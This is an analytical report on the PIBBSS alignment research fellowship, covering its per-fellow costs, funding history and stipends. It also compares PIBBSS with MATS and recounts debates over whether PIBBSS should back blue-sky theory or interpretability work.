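The smaller figures are marginal costs, which are what PIBBSS spends to add one more person to a programme that is already running. That person needs a stipend, housing and travel, but the programme doesn't need a second operations team. The average cost is higher because it also includes a share of the fixed costs. In the smallest budget, which covers ten fellows, the fixed costs are $900,000 and the marginal cost is $30,000 per fellow. An eleventh fellow would add $30,000 to the total and lower the average from $120,000 to about $112,000.

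Dividing a whole budget by the number of fellows also overstates the cost of a fellow, because the budget pays for other work. PIBBSS seems to count affiliates, who do research all year, among its technical staff. If each fellow costs $30,000, the rest of the money, which also covers operations and events, comes to between $225,000 and $244,000 per technical staff member per year in all three budgets. Most of the difference between the budgets therefore comes from how many researchers PIBBSS would employ and for how long.

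Nešić acknowledged that a donor can fund an additional fellow for $20,000 to $30,000 only after someone else has paid the fixed costs. Those costs are hard to avoid. The operations job that PrincInt advertised for 2026 paid $80,000 to $100,000, as much as three to five additional fellows would cost. The figure per fellow also depends on the extra fellow having a mentor or not needing one. If every suitable mentor is busy, another $30,000 will pay for a stipend and a desk but may not produce much research.

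### Runway, grants and stipends

When Nešić estimated that PIBBSS could use around $3 million over the next 18 months, it had enough money for about six. Gavin Leech, a donor who had volunteered on its admissions team, later wrote that PIBBSS usually had enough money for less than a year, despite its long-term strategy. That makes it hard to promise an affiliate a full year or to ask an academic to arrange leave well in advance. At the end of 2024, PIBBSS could invite only expressions of interest in the next fellowship because it was still waiting for the funding.

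Institutional funding has grown since the early cohorts. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, recommended a $239,000 grant for the summer fellowship in 2023. Chen counted a further $186,000 that year through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supported the 2024 fellowship. According to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025), Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $1,686,290 in April 2025, about seven times its 2023 grant.

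That is more than the smallest budget PIBBSS had proposed and a little over half of the middle one. But the grants were for a summer fellowship for academics, so they could not simply replace general funding for affiliates and other research staff. PIBBSS later paused affiliate enrolment, which is consistent with this limit, though it may have had other reasons. Some smaller funders also support only particular parts of the work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes its backing for a fellowship track on risks from interactions between AI systems.

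PIBBSS fellows in London in summer 2026 received $4,000 (roughly £3,000) a month plus help with housing. The Cape Town stipend is $3,000 a month plus accommodation, workday meals and a return flight. Other London programmes offered more cash that summer. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* paid £12,000 for three months, and CLR's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* paid £4,925 a month. PIBBSS's housing support makes up at least part of the difference.

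The London stipend would come to $48,000 over a full year, almost exactly what Nešić thought a top Eastern European professor would cost. For three months, it may well be a raise for such a professor, but it could be a large pay cut for an established academic in the United States. PIBBSS therefore still depends on people who can afford a pay cut or whose universities will keep paying them.

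## How PIBBSS differs from MATS and similar programmes

Researchers who can afford to live on PIBBSS's stipend can also choose other programmes. MATS is offering $6,400 a month for its January to April 2027 cohort, plus housing, meals, travel and, on technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for computing. PIBBSS pays less, so it has to attract people with a different kind of research.

### Between theory and prosaic research

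In its funding application, PIBBSS said it wanted to produce people who could lead new research agendas, rather than add researchers to agendas that already had leaders. It looked for them among established academics whose subjects were relevant to alignment but neglected there. Its examples included computational mechanics, which Shai brought into the field, and developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a network during training. Work on developmental interpretability began after Gietelink Oldenziel, who advises PIBBSS, recruited the mathematician Dan Murfet, so it is better evidence for recruiting academics in general than for PIBBSS's own programmes.

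PIBBSS placed itself between pure theory and prosaic research. It agreed with theorists, such as those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that making superintelligent AI safe will require new scientific concepts. But it thought they undervalued experiments as a source of those concepts. PIBBSS believed that well-designed experiments on today's models could produce results that also hold for other kinds of model.

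PIBBSS shared prosaic researchers' preference for working on current models and learning quickly from the results, but objected to habits they had picked up from machine learning. It thought testing a model's behaviour was not enough without also examining its internals. It also thought interpretability researchers did too little to rule out chance patterns or to check that their explanations matched what the network was doing. It expected companies to put plenty of effort into training models to behave well, and worried that people doing this work would chase benchmark scores.

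The complaint about interpretability concerns how people do it, and PIBBSS had no objection to the subject. Clarke, for example, works within interpretability and corrected the standard approach by finding that features occur in combinations. PIBBSS could therefore support a lot of interpretability research while still calling itself an alternative to the mainstream.

### Kidd's comparison with MATS

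Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024. The grant was the minimum the project needed on Manifund, and less than PIBBSS's estimate of what one additional fellow would cost. Kidd didn't expect it to make much difference to an organisation with such a large budget. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he explained his decision by comparing PIBBSS with his own programme.

Kidd described PIBBSS as mainly supporting basic or "blue sky" research, some of which has a low chance of success but could be critical if alignment turns out to be very hard. He estimated that MATS's technical research was about half basic and half applied, which he thought was the better mix for reducing risk. He still thought PIBBSS's strategy made sense, because it filled a gap in the combined research of MATS and AI companies.

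He admitted that he did not know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts, and he thought PIBBSS could provide that expertise. Ammann had impressed him with how deeply she had thought about such research, and Nešić gave him a similar impression when they talked. This endorsement of Nešić's judgement is some evidence that he understands the strategy, not just the operations, but it is little evidence of how the research turned out.

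Kidd explained the difference between the programmes using two of MATS's types of researcher. Iterators advance existing agendas by experiment, while Connectors link exploratory theory to experiment and sometimes start new agendas. Connectors often take years to develop and are in little demand on the AI safety job market, but the few who succeed usually build organisations or research teams around themselves. Shai, who co-founded Simplex, fits this description well.

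Most MATS scholars were Iterators, which Kidd attributed to the programme's design. The programme lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, much less than the 12 to 24 months he considered ideal for a Connector. MATS also chose scholars to suit established mentors, rather than for their original ideas, and its training concentrated on scientific and engineering skills. A mentor who already has a research agenda and only ten weeks to work with a scholar has good reason to pick someone who can start experiments immediately.

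The argument about length applied only to PIBBSS's affiliates, because its fellowship was barely longer than MATS's main programme. MATS has since lengthened its extension, and PIBBSS has stopped taking new affiliates.

| | MATS, 2024 | MATS, 2026 | PIBBSS, 2024 | PIBBSS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main programme | 10 weeks | 10–12 weeks | 3 months | 3 months |
| Longer stay | 4 months | 6–12 months | 6–12 months or more | Closed to new affiliates in March |

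About 80% of fellows who apply for the extension now get it, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Completing both phases takes roughly 8 to 15 months, which overlaps with Kidd's ideal length. PrincInt's two-year posts in Toronto are also long enough, but they are only for the mathematics of interpretability.

More time does not necessarily produce more Connectors. When MATS reviewed its 2024 extension, it found that scholars mainly used the extra months to finish experiments and write them up as papers. About 75% published their results in some form. Of the 16 who answered a survey on their plans, almost all hoped to join an existing safety organisation. MATS knew of one scholar who had co-founded a new organisation.

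Mentors still shape selection at MATS in 2026. Applicants choose a broad track and then apply to streams, each built around the research agenda of one or more mentors. Fellows' control over their projects varies between streams. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the project's direction, while Anthropic's mentors pitch projects to fellows, who can also pitch their own. One biosecurity mentor gives fellows a lot of freedom to define a project. Another MATS mentor, who thought most of the projects at a recent poster session were fairly shallow, has tried choosing people who would be happy to sit and think for the whole programme. Mentor-led selection can favour Connectors when the mentor wants them. PIBBSS also gave mentors the final decision, though its applicants had to write a research proposal first.

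In other respects MATS has moved closer to PIBBSS. It now invites technical researchers with no machine learning experience, and it opened a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. MATS lists Simplex and Timaeus among the organisations its alumni have founded. PIBBSS also lists Simplex as a success, and both claims are fair because each programme had supported one of Simplex's two founders.

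### The dispute over interpretability

Kidd's main reservation was that PIBBSS might be leaving speculative basic research for mainstream interpretability. He thought the shift could open up more funding but would be a mistake, because the field needed a home for "weird ideas". His position is a little unclear because he also counted interpretability as basic research when he described MATS's portfolio, and noted that large funders had been moving away from it. His worry makes most sense if he meant that PIBBSS would add less to a subject that other programmes already supported.

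Ammann replied in the comments on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, stressing that she no longer ran the organisation. She agreed that its priorities had been changing since 2023, and said she hadn't been entirely happy with the research of its first two years. She had seen many theories that seemed compelling but led nowhere, because nothing forced the researchers to make their abstract ideas testable. She now wanted ambitious projects that began with theory, drew on other disciplines and found a way to learn from experiments. She still welcomed theories that couldn't yet be tested, but thought finding a test would be a large part of making progress on them.

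Ammann described the goal with a scale of "idea readiness", borrowed from the one engineers use to rate how close a technology is to practical use. PIBBSS would take ideas from levels 1–3 to levels 5–7, where they would have some early evidence and be part of the wider discussion. She saw few other places where such early ideas could develop, and gave Shai's research as an example, even though it had a head start.

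This reasoning also led her to aim for 10 to 15% of the fellowship's projects to be in machine learning. She expected these projects to be useful in themselves, and thought a cohort worked better with a few empirical researchers than with almost none.

In defending PIBBSS, Teixeira defined blue-sky research as work that seeks new concepts without pressure to produce short-term applications, and said it was still PIBBSS's central focus. However, they preferred to test ideas on current AI early rather than work through philosophy and then mathematics before any engineering. They said this preference had influenced the first group of affiliates most, and that the fellowship should not be limited to their taste. They saw a case for hosting more theoretical work, especially after MIRI's recent change of direction.

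Another commenter doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had depended on quick feedback from the technology of their day, and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them. Teixeira thought it would, and expected that Carnot and Shannon had benefited from contact with the industry of their time. Teixeira did not discuss Darwin, the hardest of the three to fit to this view.

An interpretability researcher who had recently mentored for PIBBSS objected to the word "mainstream". The mentor wanted empirical researchers to make up 10 to 20% of a cohort, with about half of them working on interpretability. They had seen theorists and experimenters learn from each other at a PIBBSS retreat, and argued that interpretability needed unusual ideas as much as any other subject did.

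The mentor also expected PIBBSS to accept people MATS might reject. The mentor argued that a programme selecting the top 10% of applicants by competence is less likely to get the 10% with the most varied backgrounds. This seems to conflict with PIBBSS's claim to recruit people of a "higher caliber" than other programmes. Both could be true if the two programmes measure different things, since an excellent law professor might do badly on a coding test.

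These proposals would have left the fellowship mostly non-empirical, so the disagreement about it was fairly small. Kidd's worry applies more strongly to the affiliates, because Teixeira's preferences counted for more there and Shai, the best-known affiliate, worked on interpretability. A percentage for the fellowship alone would not include the affiliates.

### Whether basic research can pay off in time

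Kidd valued PIBBSS partly as insurance. He thought AI systems might become good enough to do much of the alignment research themselves, which would make slow human research less important. Basic research would matter more if that plan failed, if AI's abilities suddenly outgrew its alignment, or if advanced AI took longer to arrive than he expected. Von Stengel, the 2024 fellowship lead, thought this view was too narrow and believed that a better understanding of minds and learning would be valuable in many scenarios and could soon help prosaic research.

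A sceptic in the comments doubted that theoretical work would be useful as insurance against a sudden jump in AI capability. Prominent alignment methods already assumed that AI would improve gradually, which makes the problem much easier. Even if theorists produced good work for a sudden jump, developers would probably keep using the easier methods. Those methods would be adequate if progress was gradual and fail if it was not, so the theory would make no difference either way. The sceptic allowed two exceptions but thought both unlikely. Researchers might find evidence of a coming jump strong enough to make companies stop or change their plans, or they might invent a method so good that companies preferred it even under gradual progress.

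The insurance works only if alignment is unusually hard, the research finishes in time, and developers use it. If the chances were 30%, 20% and 10%, each assuming the previous conditions were met, the research would matter in 0.6% of cases. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the sceptic's point about developers is so damaging. If developers are unlikely to use the research, the overall chance that it matters is low however good the theory is. The sceptic did not conclude that the work was worthless, since a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can still justify the cost.

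Kidd answered that the speed of the jump mattered less to him than how soon advanced AI arrived. He thought research on the foundations of agency would be most useful in two situations. In one, AI progress stalls and researchers have time to design a reliable system. In the other, governments or companies halt work on superintelligence while existing AI systems try to solve alignment, and the earlier theory helps people judge the answers. The sceptic found the second situation the most persuasive argument for such research. Human theorists would have a smaller task than solving alignment, but they would have to develop the theory before the AI systems start.

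In its application, PIBBSS gave significant weight to superintelligent AI arriving within about 3 to 15 years. It argued that a mature science of AI would help whether progress was sudden or gradual. That is a good reason to want such a science, but it isn't evidence that researchers can develop it soon enough.

The time available now looks shorter. METR (2026) estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. At that pace, the models would improve as much during two years of training a Connector as they used to in four. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to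 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence.

Faster progress makes a stall less likely and leaves less time for theories that take years to mature. It strengthens Kidd's other scenario, because people may soon need to judge AI-written alignment research. PIBBSS would also benefit if AI accelerated basic research as much as it accelerates model development, but METR's estimate does not cover this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety before METR could reach a conclusion.

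The field may also come to need different kinds of researcher. Someone on the MATS side of a later forum discussion predicted that AI would increasingly replace or supplement Iterators, while demand for Connectors would grow because AI agents could test their theories. This is plausible, since AI is strongest on well-defined tasks, and such a change would favour PIBBSS's approach over adding more experimenters. But it would also favour people who already have a promising theory over those who would need two years to find one, as does Nešić's call for philosophy done "FAST".

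### New fellowships in 2026

PrincInt now shares part of its niche with Iliad, which teaches and supports mathematical alignment research. The two had piloted a research residency together. Iliad's *Announcing* describes splitting the residency into a month-long course, the Iliad Intensive, and a three-month fellowship run with PrincInt in London from June to August 2026. The course covers interpretability, learning theory and the foundations of agency, among other topics, and strong students can go on to the fellowship. Separating teaching from research is a sensible response to the trouble PIBBSS's first fellows had learning machine learning while doing a project.

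Iliad selects people who excel in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, though it does not require a doctorate. Iliad and the Toronto posts make PrincInt's newer work strongly mathematical. Kidd had worried about a drift into mainstream interpretability, but a drift towards mathematics could be just as limiting for a programme that began with ecology, law and anthropology. The PIBBSS fellowship still accepts people from those fields.

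AI companies are also recruiting outside researchers directly. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot safety fellowship running from September 2026 to February 2027, with a stipend, computing support and mentors from the company. It is open to social scientists as well as computer scientists, and prioritises research ability over credentials. This makes PIBBSS's openness to other disciplines less distinctive than it was in 2023.

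The research overlaps less. OpenAI especially wants empirically grounded work on topics such as safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents, and expects a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end. More company money for such topics strengthens Kidd's case for funding basic research elsewhere. PIBBSS can also support work that might be awkward for a fellowship run by an AI company, such as Weil's liability proposal.
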